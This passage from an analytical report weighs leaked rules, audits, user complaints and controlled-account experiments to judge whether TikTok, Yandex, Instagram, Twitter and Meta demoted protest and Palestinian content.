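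The Irish Times' *How TikTok buries political content it doesn’t like* reported instead that TikTok had moved protests, marches and riots from "not recommend" to "not for feed". The newspaper seems to have combined the definition in the older column with the result in the newer one. Someone testing the app after the change should find a video of a quiet march missing from "For You" if the newspaper's reading is right, but present if the transcript's wording is. Reuter and Köver's report makes clear that the word "Removed", which appears beside several rules in the transcript, means that TikTok removed the rule, although it could be misread as an order to take videos down.

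The exemption for peaceful assemblies also leaves moderators a lot of discretion. Conflicts that "might" cause harm fall under the rule, and the local trust and safety team decides on enforcement. The text doesn't distinguish violence by marchers from violence against them, so a peaceful crowd could lose its exemption because police beat it. Similarly, TikTok said the entry on police was meant to protect the inside of police stations, but the definition could also cover officers calmly leading a protester to a van.

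### Checking the leak

Reuter and Köver talked with their source for several hours and checked the source's identity and employment contract. They published a copy of the rules, including the typing errors. They withheld the original to protect the source, so readers have to trust the two journalists for the exact wording.

Comparing leaks helps to check whether they are genuine. Tubefilter's *TikTok Moderation Guidelines Show Users Were Punished For Political Content* (2020) describes guidelines that leaked in March 2020. Like the Guardian's extracts and Netzpolitik's transcript, they list the Indonesian riots of May 1998 and the Cambodian genocide alongside Tiananmen Square, a combination few people would think of. TikTok's own answers make forgery very unlikely, even though a forger could have copied the list from the Guardian. The company confirmed to Netzpolitik that it had abolished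 the rules against criticising politicians, the police and the military in Germany, so those rules must have existed. However, the only levels of distribution it confirmed were deletion, "visible to self" and the risk tags. It did not confirm either of the labels in the protest entries.

The date of the change is harder to settle. ByteDance told the Guardian that it had retired its guidelines in May 2019, and TikTok told Netzpolitik that the big changes came "much earlier". The source said the changes followed the Guardian's article, and that the company had mentioned the bad press to employees. Reuter and Köver's *Stop complaining about us!*, a second article from the same leak, reported that a rule against criticising TikTok itself applied in Germany until at least September. This supports the source's timing, although it concerns a different rule. The four-month gap matters because Hong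 Kong's largest protests began in June. If TikTok dropped the old rule in May, it had no written instruction to demote marches as such that summer.

Most of the evidence about where the rules applied concerns Germany. TikTok confirmed that moderators in Berlin, Barcelona and, at night, Beijing handled German-language videos. The transcript also has notes marked "RU" and "DE", apparently for Russia and Germany, so the rules may have varied by country.

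The source said that moderators in Barcelona first reviewed a video after 50 to 150 views, and that moderators in Berlin reviewed it at 8,000 to 15,000 views and again at about 20,000. If those thresholds are right, a video demoted at the first review should stall at around a hundred views, and one demoted in Berlin should gain thousands of views before it stalls. A video's author could look for either pattern in hourly view counts. The source also said that moderators handled around 1,000 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every 29 seconds. They often deleted protest videos at the first review, according to the source, which is harsher than the written rule required.

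### Netzpolitik's own tests

In September 2019, Reuter and Köver searched TikTok's app and website for hashtags that were popular on other networks, including #hongkongprotest and #freehongkong. They found few or no matching videos, and some results had nothing to do with the protests. The hashtag #joshuawong, the name of a well-known activist, did not exist on the app. They also tried to upload protest videos from a test account. Those videos and some others became visible only after the reporters sent TikTok a press inquiry.

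That timing is suspicious. But the reporters reported no comparison with videos on other subjects from equally new accounts, which might also have taken time to appear in search. The results also don't fit the older rule very well. According to the published list, "not recommend" kept a video out of the feed and had no stated effect on search. Missing search results suggest a harsher label, a fault, or action against whole hashtags, which the source said TikTok could take.

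TikTok first replied that it did not remove videos about the Hong Kong protests. When the reporters asked about marking videos of demonstrations "not for feed", the company again said it did not remove them. After publication, it added that it neither removed nor demoted videos for containing Hong Kong protest content, which was its first denial of demotion.

A year later, TikTok executive Elizabeth Kanter seemed to concede more. She told a British parliamentary hearing that the company had once decided "to not allow conflict on the platform", and that this kept out some videos about the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim people in China (Axios, *TikTok executive says app used to censor content critical of China*, 2020). She then told CNN (2020) that she had misspoken and that TikTok had never had a policy on Uighurs, but she stood by the admission that early moderators took a "blunt approach" to content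 that promoted conflict. A blunt rule on conflict can easily block videos about Uighurs even if it never mentions Uighurs, so much of the original concern remains.

### Yandex News and the rule about sources

In Russia, a rule about who may supply news affected what people saw of protests. Yandex, the country's largest search engine, used to show five top headlines above the search box on its homepage. In 2017 these headlines had a daily audience of about 20 million, according to a Yandex director cited in *Codes of conduct for algorithmic news recommendation* (Daucé and Loveluck, 2021).

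From January 2017, Russian law made any news aggregator with more than a million daily users responsible for the accuracy of important public news. Richter (2016), in *New Aggregators restricted in picking news*, explains that the law exempted material copied word for word from media outlets registered in Russia. Yandex responded by dropping unregistered outlets from its headlines. The law could affect protest without mentioning it. Wijermars, in *Russia’s law 'On News Aggregators'*, argues that it gave the state indirect control over the news feed, because the state already regulated the registered outlets.

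On 26 March 2017, more than 60,000 people joined anti-corruption rallies in 82 cities, according to Meduza's *The right stuff* (2019). The Moscow Times reported that a headline about them appeared on Yandex's homepage just after noon and soon vanished. For hours, as police detained hundreds of people in Moscow, the top stories included Ukraine's refusal to admit Russia's Eurovision contestant. Yandex admitted that it had lagged behind events but denied any manual interference. Its software favoured stories that many authoritative sources were covering, and state media had largely ignored the rallies. Four experts, two of them former employees, told the newspaper that this explanation was credible but incomplete.

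Later evidence suggests they were right to want the other half. Daucé and Loveluck collected the headlines on Yandex's homepage every two hours in June 2020. All 3,011 came from just 14 outlets, though Yandex's public database had 7,107 sources. The same 14 supplied every headline they collected through December. Registration can't explain so short a list, because *Moskovsky Komsomolets* was registered and was among the 14 outlets that other Russian media cited most that June, yet none of the headlines came from it. Google News in the United States also favours a few large outlets, but many smaller ones appear occasionally.

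*Toxic assets* (Reiter, 2022) reports an explanation from former staff, who described an unpublished list of 15 approved outlets. One person who had helped compile it said that officials in the presidential administration wanted three to five outlets and settled for 15. Novaya Gazeta and Ekho Moskvy, two well-known critical outlets, were registered but not on the list. When Reiter asked about the list, Yandex replied that an algorithm chose the top stories from registered media, but did not say whether the algorithm could choose from only 15 outlets.

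The audit provides a check on the former employees' memories. Together, the employees named 14 of the 15 outlets, and 12 of those 14 also appear in Daucé and Loveluck's data. The employees spoke after the audit came out and could have read it, but if they had, they would probably have named the same 14. The audit and the employees' accounts have different weaknesses but agree closely, so together they are strong evidence of a fixed list.

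A fixed list of sources doesn't fully explain the coverage of the 2017 rallies. In *Gauging reference and source bias over time*, Kravets and Toepfl compared 30,471 results from Yandex and Google over the following 20 months, using nine search terms. In the first week, the share of web results that led to sites with information about the rallies was on average 23 percentage points lower on Yandex than on Google. Afterwards the gap averaged 7 points. The homepage list did not govern these ordinary web searches. A separate law required search engines to leave out websites on a state blacklist, including some opposition sites. The two companies' ranking systems also differ in many other ways, and Google, though useful for comparison, is not a neutral standard.

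Yandex no longer runs the news service. The company behind the social network VK (2022) announced in September 2022 that it had bought it.

### Instagram's limit on politics

In February 2024, Meta announced a rule that Instagram and Threads would no longer "proactively recommend" political content from accounts a user did not follow. Scripps News' *Instagram, Threads to no longer recommend political posts* lists the affected areas, including the Explore page and the short videos called Reels. According to the announcement quoted in FOX 5 DC's *Instagram stopped recommending political content*, followers would still get the posts and users could turn the limit off. But the limit was on by default. The Markup (2024) described its release as quiet, and by late March users were sharing instructions for turning it off.

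An openly announced rule needs no authentication, but it can still be vague. Meta's definition of political content covered posts "potentially related to things like laws, elections or social topics". Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler said in Marketplace's *On Instagram, politics is the new taboo* (2024) that he had asked Meta which words led to lower reach, and Meta would not tell him. An organiser could read the policy closely and still not know whether "meet at the town hall at six" counted as political.

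The rule applied to praise for a government as much as to criticism of it, so it is poor evidence of a wish to silence dissent. It could still affect some accounts more than others. Suppose a ministry gets 10 percent of its views from people who don't follow it, while a new protest group gets 90 percent of its views that way. If Meta stops recommending both, the ministry loses 10 percent of its views and the group loses 90 percent. But the protest group is no worse off than a new group that supports the government. Whether this counts as differential demotion depends on which comparison is fair, which can't be determined from the wording of the rule.

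Meta had been reducing political content on its apps since 2021, citing users who wanted less of it, but on 7 January 2025 it said it would phase such posts back in to meet demand, according to Xinhua's *Meta to phase back in political content on Facebook, Instagram, Threads* (2025). In *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated in September 2025, Meta says it will treat political posts more like other posts and may recommend them from accounts people don't follow. Users can still adjust how much they see. On Facebook, they do this in Content Preferences, where changing the default may bring more political posts, according to Meta's *Political Content in Feeds* (2021). Any comparison of a protest group's reach in 2024 and 2025 therefore spans a policy change.

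### Twitter's visibility filtering labels

The best-known internal labels come from Twitter. Musk gave several journalists access to company records, and in December 2022 one of them, Bari Weiss, published screenshots of the pages staff used to manage accounts. The page for Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor who had opposed Covid lockdowns, carried the label "Trends Blacklist". The conservative commentator Dan Bongino had a "Search Blacklist" label, and the activist Charlie Kirk had "Do Not Amplify". Staff called this kind of restriction "visibility filtering".

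Weiss presented the labels as proof that Twitter had lied when it denied shadow banning. Defenders of the old management replied that the 2018 denial covered only the older, total kind of ban. They are right about what the denial covered, but few users who read it would have guessed that staff could put a specific professor on a blacklist for trends.

It is harder to settle whether Twitter was politically biased. The screenshots are good evidence that it limited particular accounts, including some belonging to critics of government policy. But Weiss chose which accounts to show, and the labels came without a full record of who had applied them, why, and for how long. Readers also did not know how many left-wing accounts had the same labels. To show bias, an investigator would need the complete list of labeled accounts, with the reason for each label, and would have to compare accounts with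 similar records of breaking the rules.

### How often, and at what cost

Even if a leaked rule is genuine and clearly dated, it does not show how often moderators applied it, and its effect depends on that. Suppose protest videos on an app get 80 percent of their views from recommendations, and a rule excludes them from recommendations. If moderators apply the rule to 5 percent of these videos, and those would otherwise have been about as popular as the rest, protest videos as a group lose 4 percent of their views (0.05 × 0.8). If moderators apply it to 90 percent, the loss is 72 percent.

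Companies can also respond to the same order in different ways, so reading the order isn't enough to predict how search results will change. In 2021, a Russian court ordered restrictions on search results for "Smart Voting", a tactical voting campaign by Navalny's movement. *A story of (non)compliance, bias, and conspiracies* (2022) found that neither Google nor Yandex fully complied. Google continued to rank the opposition's own sites highly, while Yandex removed links to them.

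The absence of a written rule also doesn't prove that a platform leaves protest content alone. A model can learn to rank protest videos low without a written rule, and officials can make requests by phone. To measure a rule's effect, an investigator needs a sample of posts the rule should cover, including posts that did well, and a record of what the platform did to each. The best source is a demotion log, in which the platform records the cause, size and duration of each reduction in visibility. Without one, users can at least save their view counts from before and after the suspected demotion, split between followers and non-followers where the app allows it. A label like "not recommend" should sharply cut views from non-followers but have little effect on views from followers.

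## Palestinian content on Facebook and Instagram: weighing reports, reach data and leaked records

The most heavily documented dispute over demotion concerns Palestinian posts on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. Users have filed thousands of complaints, journalists have compared audiences, employees have leaked records, and Meta has confirmed several of the measures it took. But the evidence covers different years, apps and kinds of content, and much of it concerns removal rather than demotion, so adding it all together would overstate the evidence for demotion.

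### May 2021

In the spring of 2021, Palestinians protested against the planned eviction of families from Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood of East Jerusalem. Israeli police entered the Al-Aqsa Mosque on 7 May, and within days Hamas was firing rockets at Israel and Israel was bombing Gaza. Many users complained that their posts were disappearing or reaching few people. Meta commissioned a study from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) on the advice of its Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews its decisions. BSR published its findings in September 2022.

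BSR had access to Meta's staff and some internal data, and it found several unrelated reasons why posts may have lost visibility. One was a set of technical faults on 5 and 6 May that reduced the reach of Instagram stories, which disappear after a day, and stopped people from posting stories that contained reshared posts. The faults were worldwide, but they particularly affected people passing on footage from Sheikh Jarrah, who depended on resharing. Somebody posting their own photographs would hardly have noticed.

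Meta also deliberately demoted reshared posts. During the crisis, it used "break-the-glass" measures in Israel and Palestine that made all repeatedly reshared content less visible. Instagram's normal ranking also favoured original stories over reshared ones, until the company announced at the end of May that it would treat them equally. Neither rule mentioned politics, but both most affected posts that spread by sharing, as news of a protest usually does.

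On 11 May, users reported that Instagram was hiding search results for #AlAqsa. An employee in Meta's outsourced services had added the hashtag to a blocklist while copying terms from a US Treasury list, which included an armed group called the Al Aqsa Brigade. Most people were using the hashtag to refer to the mosque. Without inside information, outsiders could not tell this clerical mistake from an order to silence the protests.

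The most lasting cause was Meta's penalty system. When Meta removes a post for breaking its rules, the account can receive a strike, and strikes can make the account harder to find in search or push its posts lower in feeds. BSR found that Meta told users about the search penalty but not about the lower ranking, so the lower ranking was a shadow ban in the broad sense. Mistaken removals also led to strikes, which stayed in place unless the user appealed, so one mistake could reduce the reach of later posts that broke no rule.

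BSR also found that, per user, Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content, and that its software flagged possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the crisis. BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect. Meta's policy on dangerous organisations added to the imbalance because Hamas, which the policy covers, governed Gaza. The policy had no exception for praising such a group's work in government, so a resident could break it by thanking the authorities for mending a road.

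BSR found several instances of unintentional bias, but no sign that Meta or its employees meant to treat Palestinians worse. It couldn't determine a fair ratio of Arabic to Hebrew removals because Meta had no data on how much content in each language broke the rules. Meta paid for the study and supplied the data, and BSR warned readers not to treat the study as an audit. But BSR had little reason to exaggerate its client's failings, so its criticisms deserve more trust than its reassurances. Meta said it would carry out 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations and parts of another four, according to Lawfare.

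### What users reported

On 7 October 2023, attackers led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel, and Israel began a war in Gaza that had killed more than 18,000 people by mid-December. That October, Human Rights Watch asked its followers on Instagram, X and TikTok for evidence that posts about Israel and Palestine had been censored, whichever side the posts took. It asked in English, Arabic and Hebrew. By 28 November it had received 1,285 reports. It excluded reports with too little evidence and any about posts that might have incited violence or hatred. Of the remaining 1,050 cases, 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestine and one involved support for Israel.

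A platform that treats both sides identically could also produce that split, so the split alone doesn't measure Meta's bias. Suppose a platform wrongly restricts 2 percent of users in each of two camps. The larger camp has a million users, so 20,000 are restricted, and 5 percent of those report it, sending 1,000 reports. The smaller camp has 100,000 users, so 2,000 are restricted, but only one reports it. The reports split 1,000 to 1. This example assumes that restricted users in the larger camp are a hundred times as likely to report, which is extreme, so the real split is still a good reason to investigate. But supporters of Israel may well have been reluctant to send complaints to an organisation that often criticises Israel.

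To calculate a rate of censorship, Human Rights Watch would also have had to know how many similar posts Meta left alone. It acknowledged that Meta allows a significant amount of pro-Palestinian expression, and said that its cases do not necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship.

The cases are much better evidence of removal than of demotion. Someone whose post Meta removes usually gets a notice and can take a screenshot of it. In hundreds of cases, Meta removed comments such as "Free Palestine" or "Ceasefire Now" as spam. Readers don't need a comparison group to see that a short political slogan isn't spam.

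Several hundred people reported being shadow banned without notice. Some sent screenshots showing that their account was missing from search results or that other people couldn't see a post. These are fairly strong evidence, especially if several accounts get the same result. Others sent view counts from before and after they began posting about Palestine. These are weaker evidence, because followers who came for other subjects may skip posts about the war. Human Rights Watch said that many users had only a "hunch" or had noticed a sudden change in views.

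A new bug made those view counts harder to interpret. On 18 October, Meta said it had fixed the problem, which had significantly reduced the reach of stories containing reshared posts and videos. According to Fortune (2023), the company said the bug had affected accounts equally around the world. As in 2021, that could be true even if the bug did more harm to people sharing news from Gaza than to most users. Human Rights Watch kept receiving reports of shadow bans after the fix, which this bug can't explain.

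*The Platformicide of Palestine* (Cristiano, 2026) analyses a larger set of cases over a longer period. Users sent these 3,520 cases to 7amleh, a Palestinian digital-rights organisation, from January 2021 to December 2025. The table groups them by what Meta did, or what the user believed it had done.

| Action | Before 7 October 2023 | After | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspended | 689 | 498 | 1,187 |
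| Features restricted | 582 | 457 | 1,039 |
| Content removed | 447 | 432 | 879 |
| Warning | 106 | 57 | 163 |
| Reduced distribution | 57 | 38 | 95 |
| Shadow ban | 2 | 56 | 58 |
| Page unpublished | 25 | 18 | 43 |
| Other | 30 | 26 | 56 |
| All cases | 1,938 | 1,582 | 3,520 |

Only 153 cases, or about 4 percent, fall under reduced distribution or shadow bans. The real number is probably higher, because people often can't detect demotion and some restrictions also keep an account out of recommendations. Meta did this to Motaz Azaiza, a journalist in Gaza with a very large following.

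Cristiano highlights the rise in shadow bans from 2 cases to 56, but cases of reduced distribution fell over the same period, and the two categories overlap in meaning. Together they rose from 3 percent of cases to 6 percent, a much smaller change. News coverage in October 2023 may also have taught more people to call a fall in views a shadow ban. The overall rate of complaints barely changed, from about 58 a month in 7amleh's collection before 7 October to about 60 a month after it.

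Meta's replies are the most useful part of the collection. 7amleh can appeal directly to the company, and Meta reversed 926 decisions after these appeals. One involved an Instagram account with almost 70,000 followers whose stories were getting very few views. According to Cristiano, Meta restored the account's reach after the appeal, which is much better evidence of demotion than a screenshot of low numbers. In another 273 cases, Meta replied that the account was "active and unrestricted", though many of these users continued to report limits. Meta and the users could both be right if Meta had checked for penalties on the account and the posts were simply ranking low.

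Cristiano also argues that Meta made more mistakes after October 2023. The share of cases in which it admitted removing content wrongly rose from 0.8 percent to 23 percent. But he gives two different sets of figures for restored cases, one rising from 24 to 30 percent and the other from 2 to 44 percent. This makes it hard to tell whether Meta made many more errors or became more willing to admit them.

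Like Human Rights Watch, Cristiano says his cases are not a random sample and can't show whether Meta is more likely to wrongly moderate Palestinian content than other content. Later accounts tend to omit such limits. Kishtwari (2026), in *Meta Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices, Research Finds*, wrote that the research had "confirmed" systematic removal. She also wrote that Meta had named a broken rule in 1,144 cases, but the researchers had worked out the rule themselves in many of them, so Meta explained its decisions even less often than her article suggests.

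### What happened to the outlets' audiences

The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* compares engagement on the Facebook pages of 20 prominent Palestinian news organisations in the year before and the year after the Hamas attack. The journalists chose the pages themselves, so the sample did not depend on volunteers. Engagement fell by 77 percent on the Palestinian pages, while it rose by nearly 37 percent on 20 Israeli news pages and by nearly 100 percent on 30 Arabic-language pages based elsewhere, including Al-Jazeera's. If the Palestinian pages had followed the other Arabic-language pages, their engagement would have roughly doubled. It ended up almost nine-tenths below that level.

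The comparison pages make some innocent explanations unlikely. If Facebook users had lost interest in news or in the war, or if Meta had demoted all news, the Israeli and other Arabic pages should have declined too. If Meta's software generally misread Arabic, Al-Jazeera's page would have declined as well. The Palestinian dialect probably matters little here, because news organisations mostly write in standard Arabic, though it could affect how Meta's software treats readers' comments.

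Wartime disruption is harder to rule out as a cause. Israel's campaign left many people in Gaza without power or a connection, and the BBC cited reports that at least 137 Palestinian journalists had died there. Damaged newsrooms may also have posted less, and the BBC did not say whether it adjusted for the number of posts. But the outlets it named work from the West Bank, and losing readers in Gaza would explain only part of the drop. If people in Gaza had supplied 40 percent of the engagement and all of them stopped, engagement would fall from 100 to 60. For it to fall to 23, engagement from everyone else would still have to drop by 62 percent, at a time when interest in the war was rising elsewhere.

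Meta told the BBC that pages posting exclusively about the war were more likely to see an effect on engagement. This plausibly distinguishes a Palestinian news agency from Sky News Arabia, which also covers football and film stars. However, it is not a denial of demotion, since Meta's own measures may be why war posts did badly. An investigator could check by comparing each Palestinian page's war posts with its posts about the weather or exam results. If engagement fell equally on both, the cause is more likely to be the account or its audience than the subject.

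Some war footage did lose reach under a known rule. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision was about an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike at or near the Gaza hospital. Meta's software removed the video and rejected the user's appeal without human review. After the Board took up the case, Meta restored the video behind a warning screen but barred it from recommendations, even to adults. The Board considered this restriction disproportionate, given the public interest in such footage.

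The Oversight Board made the same objection about a video of Israeli hostages, so the rule affected both sides. The rule's effect on each side would depend on how much graphic footage that side had. Meta replied that some categories of content are not eligible for recommendations and took no further action.

The analysis is also limited because the BBC measured engagement, not reach. In October 2023, Facebook stopped showing the first comments beneath posts in the feed and limited by default who could comment on posts from the region. Both changes would tend to reduce comments even if just as many people saw the posts. They can't fully explain the BBC's findings, because Israeli pages in the same region gained engagement. Palestine TV, which has 5.8 million followers, also gave the BBC its own statistics showing a 60 percent drop in the number of people seeing its posts, but this evidence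 about reach covers only one outlet.

### Thresholds and leaked records

Leaked records from October 2023 show directly that Meta applied a stricter standard to Palestinians, though for comments on Instagram, not news pages on Facebook. Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell reported in the Wall Street Journal (*Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments*, 2023) that Meta tightened its filters after the Hamas attack because hateful comments were surging. When such comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, Meta tightened the filters again, but only there.

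US Senator Elizabeth Warren's office set out the newspaper's figures in a letter to Meta that December. Meta normally hid a comment as hateful when its software was 80 percent certain that the comment broke the rules. The company cut this threshold to 40 percent across much of the Middle East, and then to 25 percent for users in the Palestinian territories. Meta would therefore have hidden a comment that scored 30 percent if someone in Ramallah wrote it, but not if someone in Cairo did.

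Meta told the Wall Street Journal that more comments from Palestinians were breaking its rules, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. That alone does not justify lowering the threshold for hiding comments, because an unchanged threshold already hides more comments when more of them are hateful. Meta lowered its threshold from 40 to 25 percent. If its scores accurately estimated the probability that a comment broke the rules, 60 to 75 percent of the extra comments it hid broke none.

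However, a surge in hateful comments can also make the scores too low. Suppose 1 percent of comments broke the rules when Meta tuned the classifier and 4 percent did during the crisis, while hateful and harmless comments each looked much as they had before. The odds that a comment with a score of 25 percent breaks the rules are then

(0.25 ÷ 0.75) × (0.04 ÷ 0.96) ÷ (0.01 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 1.375

which is a probability of about 58 percent. In that case the lower threshold would be fairly reasonable. The error can also run the other way. If grieving people start using words that the classifier associates with hatred, such as the Arabic word for "martyr", their scores will be too high. Meta could settle this by having people check a random sample of the hidden comments, but it does not publish error rates for its automated moderation.

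The Intercept (2023) quoted the Wall Street Journal's finding that Meta had not been using its Hebrew hostile-speech classifier on Instagram comments because the classifier lacked enough data to work properly. Hebrew comments there were therefore not subject to any threshold for hostile speech. BSR had advised Meta a year earlier to continue work on Hebrew classifiers, so the company knew about the gap.

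An anonymous source later gave the BBC internal documents about a change, made within a week of the attack, that toughened moderation of Palestinians' comments on Instagram. This was probably the same measure, so it shouldn't count as a second one. The documents also show that an engineer had warned of "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users". Meta confirmed the change and said a "spike in hateful content" from the Palestinian territories had made it necessary. It called any suggestion that it deliberately suppressed particular voices "unequivocally false".

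Meta lowered other thresholds at around the same time, and reports often run them together.

| Content | What Meta did above the threshold | Where it lowered the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile comments on Instagram | Hid the comment | Much of the Middle East, and further in the Palestinian territories |
| Violent and graphic posts | Removed the post | Israel and Gaza, in all languages |
| Posts that might break a rule or come close | Kept the post out of recommendations | No region named |

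The public knows least about the threshold for recommendations, which probably had the largest effect on the reach of posts. Meta announced the change on 13 October, and BNN Bloomberg reported it at the time, but the company gave no figures.

It is also unclear how long the measures lasted. The Oversight Board noted that by 11 December 2023 Meta had not restored its thresholds for removing content to their earlier levels. Meta later told the BBC that it had reversed the policy changes it made at the start of the war, but did not say when.

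Meta could resolve much of the uncertainty by releasing its own counts. In a second letter to the company, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders described its reply to the first (Office of Elizabeth Warren, 2024). Meta had said that it removed or marked as disturbing more than 2.2 million items in Hebrew and Arabic in the nine days after the attack, but it did not give separate figures for each language. The senators asked again how often Meta had limited the reach of posts in each language, with and without telling the user. Warren told The Intercept (2024) that Meta was denying discrimination while "refusing to provide us with any evidence or data".

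### Did Meta demote Palestinian dissent?

Reach fell for some Palestinian publishers. Palestine TV's statistics show this, and engagement across 20 pages dropped 77 percent, which would be hard to explain if as many people were seeing the posts as before. For most of the individuals who complained of shadow bans, there is no good evidence either way.

Meta caused some of the losses. It has acknowledged blocking the Al-Aqsa hashtag, demoting reshared posts, barring graphic videos from recommendations and hiding more comments by Palestinians. But nobody has measured how much of the fall in the outlets' engagement came from these measures and how much from the war. The leaked change applied to Instagram comments, so it can't explain a fall on Facebook pages.

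Whether dissent suffered more than comparable posts depends on the measure. Meta set a stricter standard for Instagram comments by people in the Palestinian territories, which is unequal treatment whatever its justification. But the standard depended on location, so it would have hidden a Palestinian's insult to Hamas as readily as an insult to Israel, and it didn't apply to the supporters abroad who sent Human Rights Watch most of its cases. The BBC's comparison suggests that Meta demoted some news pages more than others but can't establish it. Two of the outlets the BBC named, Palestine TV and the news agency Wafa, are official Palestinian media, so their posts count as dissent only in that they oppose Israel. Experiments with matched accounts, such as one The Markup ran on Instagram, can make a fairer comparison because the investigator controls what each account posts.

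Meta knowingly chose the 25 percent threshold for Palestinians, and at least one engineer warned that the change could introduce bias. No published record shows that Meta chose it to silence their opinions, but BSR's finding of no intentional bias covers only May 2021. State pressure may also have played a role. Human Rights Watch cited media reports that Israeli prosecutors sent platforms 9,500 takedown requests in the first weeks of the war, nearly 60 percent of them to Meta, and that platforms complied with 94 percent. Those requests were for removal, and no public evidence connects them to Meta's decisions about ranking.

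## Testing a platform with controlled accounts

The people who complained about Instagram in 2023 differed in their followers, habits and past penalties, so it was hard to tell which difference had reduced their audience. An investigator can remove much of that uncertainty by using controlled accounts, which are made or run for a test. The investigator can post chosen pictures at the same hour from accounts with the same history, which makes a gap in visibility easier to explain.

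Suppose an organiser suspects that an app hides photos of protests from its hashtag pages. A test could follow these steps:

1. State the suspected lever. An observer can check "the app hides protest photos from hashtag pages", but not "the app censors us".
2. Create two groups of accounts with the same age, location, number of followers and kind of phone.
3. Establish normal visibility. Every account posts harmless photos under a new hashtag for several days, and the investigator records how many appear on the hashtag's page.
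4. Change one thing. One group posts photos of a march, and the other posts photos of an equally crowded street festival.
5. Look for the photos from other accounts, because authors can still see their own posts under a ghost ban.
6. Swap the groups' tasks and repeat the test on other days.

If the march photos go missing whichever group of accounts posts them, the accounts are probably not the cause. Measuring normal visibility matters because some pages never show every post. If a hashtag page usually shows 90 percent of new posts, one missing march photo is almost no evidence of suppression.

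### Choosing and running the accounts

New accounts are easy to match, but they may not show how a platform treats established ones. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of the advertising TikTok shows to minors, warns of this problem because platforms adjust their recommendations over time. Older accounts lent by volunteers are more realistic, but no two have the same history. An investigator can get around this by comparing how the platform treats march photos and festival photos posted from the same account, although the volunteer risks any resulting penalty.

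A small team can run a few dozen accounts by hand. Larger tests need bots, which are programs that log in, scroll and click like a user. Bots are expensive to run well. The advertising audit needed powerful computers to analyse videos as they played and people to monitor the bots continuously. These demands limited its main phase to four topics, one location and ten days.

The rarer a treatment is, the more accounts a test needs to detect it. If an app hides posts from 10 percent of the accounts that support a protest, and selects each account independently, a test with ten such accounts has a 35 percent chance of missing the practice (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). It takes 29 accounts to bring that chance below 5 percent.

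A platform may also notice that the accounts share a phone or an internet address. If it then demotes them as coordinated spam, the test itself has caused the demotion. Investigators can route each account through a different proxy server, but a poor proxy may look more suspicious than none. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, suspected that TikTok banned some of their bots because the proxies weren't in the countries the supplier had named.

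Bots can breach a platform's terms of service, although European law permits some research that does so. They also add views and likes to real people's posts, so Mosnar and colleagues kept the number of bots small and afterwards undid whatever actions they could.

### The Markup's experiment on Instagram

The Markup's *How We Investigated Shadowbanning on Instagram* describes the most relevant test of this kind. The reporters first charted public view counts for several users who said Instagram had shadow banned them. The counts fluctuated widely but showed no clear pattern, so the reporters ran an experiment instead.

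In February 2024, they created 70 accounts in seven groups of ten and ran them by hand for three weeks. The first group behaved normally, as a control. The second posted comments that looked like spam, the third posted insults, the fourth used a hashtag that Instagram had banned, and the fifth repeated comments about the Israel–Hamas war that Instagram had treated as spam when other people posted them. The sixth followed and reposted Israeli officials, news sources and campaigners for the hostages, and the seventh did the same with Palestinian journalists and ceasefire advocates.

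The reporters invented a hashtag, #markuptest, to keep other people's posts out of the results, and checked from several accounts which photos appeared on its page. Of 152 photos of pets, plants and other everyday subjects, 148 appeared at least once.

The accounts that had taken sides then posted photos of tanks, soldiers, guns and bombed buildings, with no blood, casualties or fighting. Over two rounds, only 9 of 29 war photos ever appeared on the page, compared with 158 of 172 other posts. The Markup concluded that war photos were 8.5 times more likely to be hidden:

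War photos that never appeared: 20 ÷ 29 = 69.0%

Other posts that never appeared: 14 ÷ 172 = 8.1%

69.0 ÷ 8.1 ≈ 8.5

The same counts can be put less dramatically: other posts were about three times as likely to appear (92 percent against 31 percent). Neither figure measures lost viewers, because the reporters checked a hashtag page, not people's feeds. The multiple is also imprecise. In the first week, 13 of 19 war photos stayed hidden, against 2 of 38 other posts from the same accounts, so war photos were 13 times as likely to be hidden. Still, a gap this wide is unlikely to be an accident, and Instagram notified none of the accounts.

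The reporters found no difference between the accounts that supported Israel and those that supported Palestinians. Both groups posted photos of peaceful demonstrations, tagged #istandwithisrael or #freepalestine, and then posted everyday photos tagged #markuptest. All the everyday photos appeared in the #markuptest results at least once. This is good evidence that Instagram did not routinely hide everything a new account posted after it took a side. The experiment doesn't show whether Instagram hid the demonstration photos, because the reporters measured visibility only under #markuptest.

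Comparison accounts kept the reporters from mistaking a general drop in visibility for a punishment. Two days after the spam and bullying groups posted their comments, only 24 of their 37 photos were visible under #markuptest. Visibility had also dropped for accounts that had made no such comments, to 54 of 77 photos. By the end, 55 of the 57 photos from the spam and bullying groups had appeared. The reporters never found out what caused the drop.

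They did find clear ghost bans on comments. Eight of the ten spam comments were visible to the account that wrote them and to no other logged-in user. Anyone who was logged out could also see those comments, so an investigator who checked only while logged out would have missed the bans.

The war-photo result has weaknesses too. Instagram often deleted captions containing #markuptest, and some users who searched for the tag got no results, so the hashtag may have triggered moderation. That would not explain why war photos did so much worse than other photos under the same tag. A filter against copied images might explain the gap, because the war photos were public-domain pictures already available online, mostly from the Israeli military. Posting pictures of ships or bridges that were just as widely available online would have tested this. The accounts were also new, and they shared devices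 and internet addresses. Because the observations were not independent, The Markup did not test for statistical significance.

Meta had announced a stricter threshold for recommendations in October 2023, which could have kept the war photos off the hashtag page. Meta denied deliberately suppressing particular voices, and later repeated that denial to the BBC. The results are consistent with the denial, because accounts on both sides posted the war photos. But a rule against pictures of soldiers could still hide footage from protesters who film troops in their streets.

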